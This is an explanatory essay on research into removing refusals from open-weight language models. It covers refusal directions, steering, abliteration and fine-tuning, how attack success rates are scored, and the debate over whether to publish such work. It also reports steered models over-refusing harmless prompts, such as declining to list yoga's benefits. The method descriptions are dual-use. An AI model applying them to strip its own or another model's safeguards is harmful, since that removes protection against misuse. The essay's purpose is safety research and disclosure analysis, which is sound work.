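# Publishing research that removes AI refusals: attack scores, who benefits, and disclosure norms

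## What refusal is and how it can be removed from an open model

Refusal is a language model's trained tendency to decline requests it identifies as harmful. For example, a commercial chatbot will normally decline to help someone build a weapon. Developers train this tendency deliberately, and in many models it is the main safeguard against answering harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers have shown that a person with a copy of a model's parameters can remove this tendency while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. Many of these researchers work on safety, and they publish their findings, often with a score for how frequently the altered model complied.

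### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, developers teach a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text by adjusting its parameters, also called weights. They teach it to refuse later, in post-training, when they turn it into an assistant. They usually start by training it on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, and developers reward the ones that fit their policy.

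Training a model to refuse only harmful requests is harder than it sounds. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model should refuse the first and answer the second, but one that has learned to react to the word "shoot" will refuse both. Refusing a harmless request in this way is called a false refusal. Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the stock apology in the training examples. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer false refusals and stayed about as safe.

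Wording can also change whether a model refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about igniting fireworks material that OpenAI's o3 answered in full when it was phrased neutrally but refused when blunter phrasing hinted at bad intent, though both versions asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved from judging the request to judging the answer. The training reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well.

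Safety examples make up a small part of training. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data of its open model family along with the models, and its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists 2,268,468 worked examples for the smaller of its two reasoning models. Of these, 89,642, or about 4%, came from safety collections. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, later tested the models at each stage on a standard set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. That fell to 8.9% after training on the worked examples and 7.6% after the remaining stages. A sister model for ordinary chat finished at 3.9%. The safety examples may not account for the whole drop, since the other 96% changed the model too. Still, a small amount of safety training accompanied a large change in behavior, and there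 is little reason to think it erased what the model had learned before, so a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it.

### Open and closed weights

People can use a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface, and the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them.

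The developer of a closed model can add safeguards beyond trained refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several for the two larger models in that family. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer midway. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output in real time, and others look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. A developer can also ship filters with open weights, but anyone who downloads the model can trivially disable them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

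Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two releases by the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think this is a real barrier to casual misusers. But a takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and a developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

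Bengio and colleagues weigh this against real benefits. Open weights let groups that can't afford to train a large model adapt one to a neglected language or a medical task, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They also let outsiders study a model from the inside, which made most of the research on refusal possible. Open-weight models are no longer far behind the best models. Raschka (2026) put the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

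Ordinary users of a closed model have black-box access, which means they can only send text and read the replies. An attacker with this access has to find a prompt whose wording gets past the safeguards (a jailbreak). Anyone who has a model's open weights has white-box access and can read and change its parameters and internal activity. Changing these, rather than the prompt, is called a white-box intervention. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, write that such changes threaten only open-weight models. That is slightly too strong, because some developers let customers train closed models further through a paid service, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have weakened safeguards this way. But the developer runs the service and can inspect the training data or close the account.

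### Directions in a model's internal activity

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but its internal activity changes. As the model processes a prompt, it turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and revises that list through many layers before it produces a word. In the early layers, the numbers mostly reflect which words are present, and in later layers they reflect more abstract properties, such as the topic, the tone, or whether the request looks harmful.

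Researchers treat such a list of numbers as a position in a space, much as two numbers fix a position on a map. A direction in that space is a pattern in which many of the numbers shift together. North is a direction on a map, and one can measure how far north a town lies without considering the rest of its location. Suppose that a model's activity lies far along some direction whenever the model is about to refuse, and hardly along it otherwise. That direction might cause refusal or merely accompany it. To show that refusal depends on the direction, a researcher has to show that the model stops refusing harmful requests when the direction is suppressed and starts refusing harmless ones when it is added. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported both results, and "refusal direction" became the usual name for the pattern.

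Arditi and colleagues warned that the "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a person could interpret. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals, some on safety grounds and some because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear, and finds distinct directions rather than a single one. Yet steering along these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises other experiments in which recognising harm and refusing were separable, so a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. The refusal direction can be used to control refusal in many models, but nobody has fully described the underlying mechanism.

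### Steering, abliteration and fine-tuning

Steering means strengthening or weakening a pattern such as the refusal direction while the model runs. It doesn't change the weights, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the steering stops. Steering can remove refusals or cause them. When Arditi and colleagues strengthened the refusal direction in one model, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

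Abliteration (from "ablation" and "obliteration") removes the refusal direction from the model's weights, which makes the change permanent. Arditi and colleagues proved that their permanent edit has exactly the same effect as suppressing the direction everywhere while the model runs, so it adds nothing as an experiment. It matters a great deal in practice because steering must be applied every time the model runs, whereas an abliterated model is a file that people can use without any knowledge of this field.

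Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. It is the oldest of the three routes and the least specialised, since developers also use it to install refusal. Removing refusal this way does not require a theory of how refusal works. It does require examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, which abliteration does not need. Fine-tuning can also teach new skills or restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove, and it can weaken refusal by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues built a test around a well-meaning user who trains a model on harmless data, unintentionally damages its safeguards, and then shares the result.

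A stripped model is a copy of an open-weight model that has lost its refusals through any of these methods, and many now circulate. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights.

### Why safety researchers remove refusal

Researchers remove refusal partly to find out how it works. In April 2024, Arditi and colleagues posted a preview of their results, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They had set out to find a "refusal circuit", the components that produce a refusal. They traced a rough outline of one but learned little from it, and made more progress by looking for a pattern in the model's activity as a whole. They tested their explanation by switching refusal off. If a supposed cause of refusal is the real one, removing it must stop the refusals. Without this test, the paper would have shown only a correlation.

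Knowing where a model represents refusal also helps people strengthen it. Latif and colleagues list several defences based on the work on internal directions. Refusal-feature adversarial training suppresses the refusal pattern during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse under attack. Other methods preserve a safety direction while a developer trains the model to reason, or protect the relevant internal patterns while a user adapts it to a new task. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to improve refusals, so that the model still declines the same requests but explains why and offers a constructive alternative.

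The remaining use of refusal removal is to measure what an open model can do without its safeguards. A developer who tests the model only with safeguards in place learns only how it behaves for people who don't modify it. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measure the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate that capability by multiplying how often the model complies with dangerous requests by how accurately it answers multiple-choice questions on related knowledge. In the two model families they tested, the gap was wider in larger models. They acknowledge that the estimate is indirect, because answering a multiple-choice question correctly is very different from giving someone workable instructions. A direct test would need a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. They know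 of no such set, and publishing one would be hazardous.

This kind of test is widely supported but rarely used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires studying the model under malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

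An intervention that works for any of these purposes also works for someone who just wants a model that never refuses. This makes the research dual-use, meaning that the same result can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Some researchers respond by releasing only part of their results. *Ablating Safety* (2026), which studies the removal of alignment for security work, released its scoring code, cleaned-up prompts and overall figures, but withheld or restricted the altered models and the prompts that could enable harm.

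The value of such caution depends on marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues define the marginal risk of a model release as the extent to which it raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a publication, it is the harm that the paper adds beyond what people could already do without it. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because fine-tuning could already undo refusal and their simpler method made this only a little easier. That argument was sensible in 2024, but it is less clear how long it will hold, because a published method remains available while the models it applies to improve. Arditi and colleagues themselves expected the danger from misuse to grow with capability. Bengio and colleagues also note that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even when the increment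 from each looks acceptable by itself. Measurement has settled little so far. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models, and without one a claim of low marginal risk rests mostly on plausibility.

Papers on refusal removal often summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a human or automated judge rules that the safeguard failed. A developer can read a high rate as a warning about the next release, but someone looking for a model without refusals can read it as a recommendation.

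## How the papers score refusal removal, and what the scores measure

### How Arditi and colleagues tested refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, first with no intervention and then with the refusal direction suppressed. They graded every answer in two ways.

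The first score, the refusal score, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and as a non-refusal otherwise. This method takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it miscounts gibberish and refusals in unlisted wording as non-refusals. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and added a safety score, using Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, to label each answer safe or unsafe. The models refused nearly all the requests without the intervention, but suppressing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers.

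The researchers then took 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answer, and added the direction instead of suppressing it. The models began to refuse. This second result matters because a crude enough disturbance might stop a model from refusing, but it is much harder to see how that alone would make a model politely decline harmless requests.

To compare their method with earlier attacks, Arditi and colleagues used a different test, HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on language models that uses its own trained classifier as the judge. They ran 159 of its requests on the six of their models that HarmBench had already covered, and reported the attack success rate (ASR). Their table compares the permanent weight edit with six attacks that change only the prompt, and with a baseline of no attack. The experiment on harmless requests doesn't fit in such a table, so a finding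 about how refusal works appears there as one more jailbreak, ranked by how often it succeeds. The ranking also compares prompts that might work on a closed model with an edit that needs access to the weights.

### What the percentage counts

In its simplest form, an ASR is a fraction:

ASR = (successes counted by the judge) ÷ (requests in the test)

Arditi and colleagues tested their edited version of Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, with and without Llama-2's default system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. The attack succeeded on 36 of 159 requests (22.6%) with the system prompt and 127 (79.9%) without it. The weights, requests and judge were the same both times.

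| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

HarmBench's rules call for the default system prompt, which makes sense for a closed model, where the developer controls it. Arditi and colleagues point out that a person who holds the weights can leave the prompt out. The higher Llama-2 figures, measured without it, are therefore the relevant ones for judging what an open model will do for someone who wants compliance. The lower figures measure only how the edited model behaves when its user keeps the developer's instructions in place. A reader who saw only the 4.4% for Llama-2 70B might wrongly conclude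 that the largest model resisted the edit.

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about the same with or without their system prompt. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but after further tests Arditi and colleagues concluded that this did not account for the whole difference between the two families. The families may also respond differently to system-level instructions in general.

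In the first column, the unmodified Qwen 14B already complied with 9.5% of the requests, so the edit does not account for all of its 84.3%. The table has no matching baseline for unmodified models without a system prompt, so it does not show how much of Llama-2's increase comes from dropping the prompt alone.

### One intervention, scored as a defense and as an attack

Researchers who use steering to make a model safer often report attack success rate (ASR) too, but they want it to fall. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of narrower patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a pattern closely tied to refusal, strengthened it, and then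 attacked the model through conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. The average ASR fell from 55.9% to 32.6%. The paper also cites parallel work on the same model in which other researchers weakened refusal patterns, presented the result as a jailbreak, and used ASR to measure how well the attack worked.

Steering lowered the ASR from 55.9% to 32.6%, but it also harmed the model in ways the ASR doesn't measure. The model refused 68% of one set of safe prompts, up from 6%. Its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 36.0% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 82.5% to 35.6% on grade-school mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues also tried telling the model, in its system prompt, to consider safety before responding. That brought the ASR down to 29.4%, slightly lower than steering did, with almost no loss of accuracy, although refusals of safe prompts rose to 18%.

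A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. This is a practical problem for steering, since *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) notes that ordinary steering toward refusal makes models refuse all instructions. The paper proposes a second pattern that acts as a condition, so that the steering takes effect only for certain kinds of request. *AlphaSteer* (2025) starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described and likewise adds it to make a model reject malicious prompts.

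Some steering papers use the ASR to measure how much steering weakens refusal by accident. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models in random directions and found that harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The abstract of the later conference version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar side effect from steering meant to make a model more compliant or to keep its output in a fixed format. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering one model toward "self-awareness" raised its ASR from 4% to 42%.

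If random interference sometimes stops a model from refusing, as these accidents suggest, then a drop in refusals is weaker evidence that refusal depends on a particular direction. The experiment in which Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests therefore matters more. The accidents also show that steering, like fine-tuning, can weaken refusal unintentionally.

The papers also differ in how they score nonsense. Korznikov and colleagues told their judge to classify incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. The word list that Arditi and colleagues used for their refusal score would count the same answers as non-refusals. A method that made a model incoherent would therefore leave it looking safe on the first measure but appear highly effective at removing refusals on the second.

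### Answers that comply without helping

An attacker wants a useful answer, and avoiding a refusal is only the first step. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. In the published example, GPT-4 seemed to begin giving dangerous instructions, but Souly and colleagues found that the full answers from their own attempt were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

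They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that gives credit for substance. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. These two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so any refusal scores zero. An answer that complies but rates only 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. Scoring by word list would count it as a complete success.

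Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human raters. Five paid labelers rated four models' answers to a range of jailbreak prompts, producing median ratings for 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word list overstated success by 0.48 on average, more than any other judge they tried. Its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so attacks it rated highly tended to be ones that people rated poorly. The HarmBench classifier overstated success by only 0.01 on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the human one. Arditi and colleagues used that classifier for their ASR, so their comparison table is more reliable than their refusal score.

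Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks which get past a refusal produce poor answers because they damage the model's performance, for example by burying the question in an odd encoding. They tested this on Dolphin, a model whose refusals had been removed. A jailbreak could not make Dolphin more willing to answer, so any change in its score had to reflect its ability to answer. The prompts that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The same prompts also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy when wrapped around harmless exam questions.

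StrongREJECT still relies on a language model to judge the quality of a harmful answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by using questions with known answers, including school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models refuse these questions, in some experiments through instructions or further training, and in another by rewording mathematics problems to trigger a model's existing safeguards (their simplest example is "1 bomb + 1 bomb"). They then applied eight methods of getting past the refusals and checked whether the answers were correct.

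The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy after the jailbreak only on questions that the model agreed to answer, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the success rate. One of their models originally solved about 94% of the school mathematics problems. The worst attack imposed a tax of 91%, which implies that the model got only about 8% right. Across all their experiments, the largest tax was 92%. Some methods barely reduced accuracy, and there was no clear relationship between how often a method succeeded and how much accuracy it destroyed, so an ASR can't be used to estimate the tax, even roughly.

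Despite this, stripped models may still be harmful. Most of the methods that greatly reduce accuracy change the prompt, which distorts the question and makes it harder to answer. Changing the weights leaves the question intact. Nikolić and colleagues included fine-tuning among their eight methods and found that it largely preserved accuracy. They did not test abliteration, but Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on models edited this way. For the largest model in each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Llama-3 70B's mathematics score, for example, went from 91.2% to 90.8%.

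The only consistent loss was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The same five models dropped by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test's questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to topics that models refuse. They also considered all their coherence measures flawed. Still, the evidence suggests that the complaint about empty jailbreaks applies much more strongly to prompt attacks than to weight changes. If a model with its refusals removed has a high ASR from a good judge, it probably answers about as well as it can.

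For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would create no new hazard. This was a responsible choice, but it means a model could score perfectly by repeating what a search engine would have found. A high score is therefore almost no evidence of marginal risk, and the test was not built to determine how well a model can answer a dangerous question.

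### When the judge is wrong

Most studies need thousands of verdicts, too many for experts to give by hand, so the ASR usually depends on an automated judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight prompt attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results with a word list, a trained classifier, and a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions.

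The word-list and language-model scores differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Out of 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models), the word list counted 144 successes, or 96.0%, and the language model counted 4, or 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the selected answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because that model took translation to be the task. The word list counts such an answer as a success because it contains no apology.

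Each judge ranked a different set of attacks near the top, so the other judges are not simply stricter versions of the word list. For an attack that wraps the request in a story, the trained classifier marked none of 150 cases as successes, while the language model marked 56. Nguyen and colleagues add that disagreement does not show which judge is mistaken, since two judges may use different definitions of success. Finding mistakes requires answers that people have already labeled.

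*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set of 400 answers, the most accurate judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The HarmBench classifier agreed 88.3% of the time. The second set was harder because its makers had left out all explicit refusals. People had judged 73 of its 330 answers to be successful. One of the weaker judges classified 85.5% of all 330 answers correctly, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successful were failures according to the human labels.

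Mu's figures imply that that judge counted about 85 answers as successes, of which some 30 were false alarms, and missed about 18 real successes. It got nearly one verdict in seven wrong, but its ASR would have been about 26%, not far from the human figure of 22%, because the mistakes mostly canceled out. They may not cancel in a study where real successes are rarer or where one method produces many more borderline answers than another, so a judge that gives a plausible total in one experiment can give a misleading one in the next.

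Five of Mu's six judges need a general-purpose language model to read the answers. An ordinary model may refuse because the answers are harmful, so Mu used a model with its refusals removed for all five. Souly and colleagues had also needed such a model for their measurements, to separate willingness to answer from ability.

People are an imperfect standard too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. They add that "harmful" has no clear definition, unlike success in older research on image classifiers, where an attack worked if the system mistook, for example, one animal for another. They also describe how a developer can guarantee a defense a perfect score by using the judge as a filter and blocking every answer it labels unsafe, even if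 a different judge would find unsafe answers among the rest.

Most of this evidence on judges comes from prompt attacks, so the exact error rates may not apply to stripped models. A stripped model's answers should generally be easier to judge, because the question is plain and the answer is usually on topic. Some answers are still borderline, such as those that add a long warning, give only general information, or agree to help but include nothing specific. A test of refusal removal needs to distinguish a model that no longer refuses from one that refuses in new words, and word lists are particularly poor at this.

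### The number of attempts and the number of requests

Researchers often let an attack try several times and count a request as a success if any attempt works. Nguyen and colleagues show how strongly this affects the result. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, even though the attack itself has not improved. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on one model, the attack that had led by 32 percentage points fell behind by 50.

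They also tested repetition without an attack. Llama-2 7B had refused all 50 requests when asked once. They then made each request 100 times, using the original wording and a common default amount of randomness. Its ASR rose from 0% to 100% when scored by the word list, and to 50% when scored by the language model. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Still, the 50% suggests that training had made unsafe answers unlikely but not impossible, and that a single refusal is weak evidence of how a model will respond when asked the same thing many times.

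Generating several answers to each request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly passes 5.8% of failed answers, like the best one on Mu's first set, would pass at least one of ten worthless answers about 45% of the time if its errors were independent. Judges probably make similar mistakes on similar answers, which would lower that figure, but more answers would still raise the chance of a false pass. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by generating a single answer to each request with no randomness.

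A refusal rate measured on a small number of requests is imprecise, even if every response is scored correctly. If a model still refuses 8 of 100 test requests after refusal removal, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 4% to 15%. Another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different rate. A second model that refused 5 of 100 would therefore not be measurably more compliant.

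In the Llama-2 7B example, the interval runs from about 17% to 30% for the 36 successes out of 159, and from about 73% to 85% for the 127 successes without the system prompt. That difference is far too large to be chance. For Qwen 7B, the gap between 79.2% and 74.8% amounts to seven answers, and chance could easily account for it. Souly and colleagues calculated that a score from their larger set of 313 requests is accurate to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence in the worst case, and they warned that even this set was too small to measure a model's robustness definitively.

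An interval like this reflects only the chance variation in sampling similar requests, not whether the requests were well chosen. In AdvBench, a popular collection of 520 requests, Souly and colleagues found 24 that asked for bomb-making instructions. Those 24 are more like one request than 24 separate ones, and such duplicates make a test look more precise than it is. Other collections include requests that models answer without any attack, and these count as successes for every attack. For example, GPT-4 readily answered a request about ways to use marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places.

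These differences make it unsafe to compare rates from separate papers. The 79.9% for Llama-2 7B, the 32.6% for Phi-3 Mini and the 42% for a model steered toward self-awareness come from different models, requests and attack conditions, so ranking them would be meaningless. With open-weight models, anyone can rerun the comparison under matched conditions, because the published weights don't change. Rando and colleagues complain that developers update closed models without notice, so nobody can repeat an old test.

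### What else changes when refusal goes

Standard tests of ability can miss changes in how a model behaves. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusal. Two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and an abliterated copy of each read briefings about companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share would rise or fall. The four models made 21,600 decisions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five repetitions. The original models refused none of their 10,800, so any difference between an original and its copy had to be a side effect of abliteration.

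The abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals. The Gemma copy predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the Qwen copy 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The general rise in share prices during the period doesn't explain the gap, since both models in each pair received identical briefings and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The added optimism didn't make the models better forecasters, and none of them beat simply holding the market.

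The finding about optimism is the strongest because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. Other findings are more tentative. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions, but Fafuła finalized the list of such words only after the run. A registered prediction about low confidence failed because almost no decisions fell below the chosen threshold. Fafuła also reports that abliteration moved stated confidence in opposite directions in the two model families, but on a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average rose by 0.109 while Gemma's fell by only 0.008. Gemma's change is statistically detectable but seems too small to matter in practice.

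The main result also warrants caution because both abliterated models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure is not fully public, and the experiment used one task in one language. In preliminary checks of their own edited models, Arditi and colleagues had seen no change in personality or in behavior outside refusal. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models and methods differed and a shift of a few percentage points in stock predictions would not show up in casual conversation. But Fafuła's result undermines the assumption that an abliterated model differs from the original only in its refusals.

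One abliterated model in the study came with an outdated template for formatting messages, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed the fault by checking the text each model received, then discarded the affected results and reran that part. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed by different methods, and the cleaner experiment reversed its conclusion about stated confidence. Anyone who downloads a stripped model and compares it with the original may therefore be measuring differences in template or compression. A stripped model might also have a low ASR because a faulty template garbled its instructions, rather than because its refusals survived.

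### What a reader can take from a reported rate

An ASR measures only a model's willingness to answer dangerous requests. A developer who takes a high ASR as a warning still doesn't know how much harm a release would cause, because that depends on whether the model's answers are correct and on what people could already find elsewhere.

A percentage alone is more useful to someone who wants a model without refusals than to the developer, because that person mainly wants to know whether the model will answer. The percentage does not show whether the answers are right, and a person without expertise may be unable to tell.

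For other researchers, the rate is mostly useful within a single study, where the requests, the judge and the number of attempts stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that papers define success explicitly, give competing attacks the same number of responses, validate the judge, and report how failures accumulate when someone keeps asking. Much of this would take little effort. For example, a paper with 36 successes out of 159 can report both numbers and the interval in one line.

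A baseline is equally easy to report, and it should include the obvious alternative as well as the unmodified model. O'Brien and colleagues' results, for example, would look much better without the row for a simple system prompt. Papers on weight edits often test for lost ability, though Fafuła's experiment suggests that these tests should cover behavior as well as exam scores. Papers should also report false refusals, especially when the intervention is meant to make a model safer.

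The quality of harmful answers is the hardest part to report. Nikolić and colleagues propose that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training as a proper baseline. Researchers would then test the models in fields such as cybersecurity, where they can check answers objectively. These tests would come much closer to measuring danger than an ASR does. Their results would be the most useful for decisions about release but also the riskiest to publish, because they would show people seeking to misuse models which ones give dangerous answers that work.

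## The case for publishing in full

Arditi and colleagues published their method, their scores and the code behind both. In 2024 they gave two different defenses of that decision.

The first argument came with the April preview. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* asks whether it was "net good" to publish a new way to jailbreak a model's weights. The researchers argued that fine-tuning could already undo safety training cheaply, and that every chat model they had tested also had a public base model, the version from before safety training. They concluded that disclosure introduced no new risk.

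Arditi and colleagues weakened their claim in the October 2024 version of the paper. They conceded that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models, since it could remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $5, and maintained only that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing such models. The ethics statement no longer mentions base models, and it adds a warning that the risk of misuse, probably low at the time, "could become significant in the near future" as models improve.

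The October claim is much easier to defend. The earlier claim of "no new risk" is false if even one person who couldn't have fine-tuned a model used the simpler method to remove its refusals. The October claim can be true even if there are such people, as long as they don't change the overall risk much. But that depends on how many people the simpler method would help, which the paper doesn't estimate.

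There is good evidence that models stripped of refusals were already available in April 2024. The forum post *what does abliteration actually cost* dates uncensored models on public hosting sites to at least 2023, when Eric Hartford released one fine-tuned on data without refusals. So someone who wanted a model that wouldn't refuse could download one before anybody had published the refusal direction.

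The point about base models is weaker. A base model has no training as an assistant, so it is not equivalent to a chat model with its refusals removed. The Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers 39% of the time, far below the compliance rates that researchers have measured in some chat models with their refusals removed, although the tests differ and the comparison is loose. The argument also does not apply to a developer who publishes only the chat model.

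The method for removing refusals was new, but models without refusals were already available. After a discussion in the comments, the researchers added a section to the April post that separated their contribution from earlier work. Other groups had already extracted directions related to harm and refusal. One had found that steering against refusal changed a model's multiple-choice answers but didn't get past its refusals in ordinary written replies. The case for publication depends on models without refusals having been available already, which is reasonable, since someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to care how its refusals were removed.

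### What publication is meant to achieve

Low risk alone does not justify publishing, so the case also depends on the benefits. The April post argues that the result would inform decisions about whether to release more powerful models openly, and would push researchers toward safety training that is harder to undo. The paper adds that policy needs a scientific consensus on the limits of current safeguards.

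Suppose a company has trained a model to refuse 99% of harmful requests and is deciding whether to publish the weights. If anyone can easily remove the refusals, the 99% figure doesn't show how the model will respond to someone who wants to misuse it. The company should decide as though it were releasing the model without refusals. It is unlikely to accept this without a demonstration, and misusers who find a weakness have little reason to announce it. If researchers also keep quiet, developers and legislators won't learn about weaknesses that misusers already know.

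A private warning would have reached too few people. The 13 models in the experiment came from several companies, and the weakness came from a style of safety training that the whole industry used. People who developed open models later also needed to know, and nobody could have identified them all in 2024.

The hope for better defenses is harder to assess. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an old experiment on image classifiers. Researchers found the change to an image that best fooled the classifier, then repeatedly looked for the next best change that used none of the earlier ones. Carlini recalls that they found perhaps fifty, which became somewhat less effective but still worked. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, brings up a newer study of language models in which researchers retrained a detector after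 each successful attack and attacked it again. The attacks were still succeeding after 70 rounds. Carlini had expected this, because the space of possible attacks is so large that a defender can hardly rule them all out.

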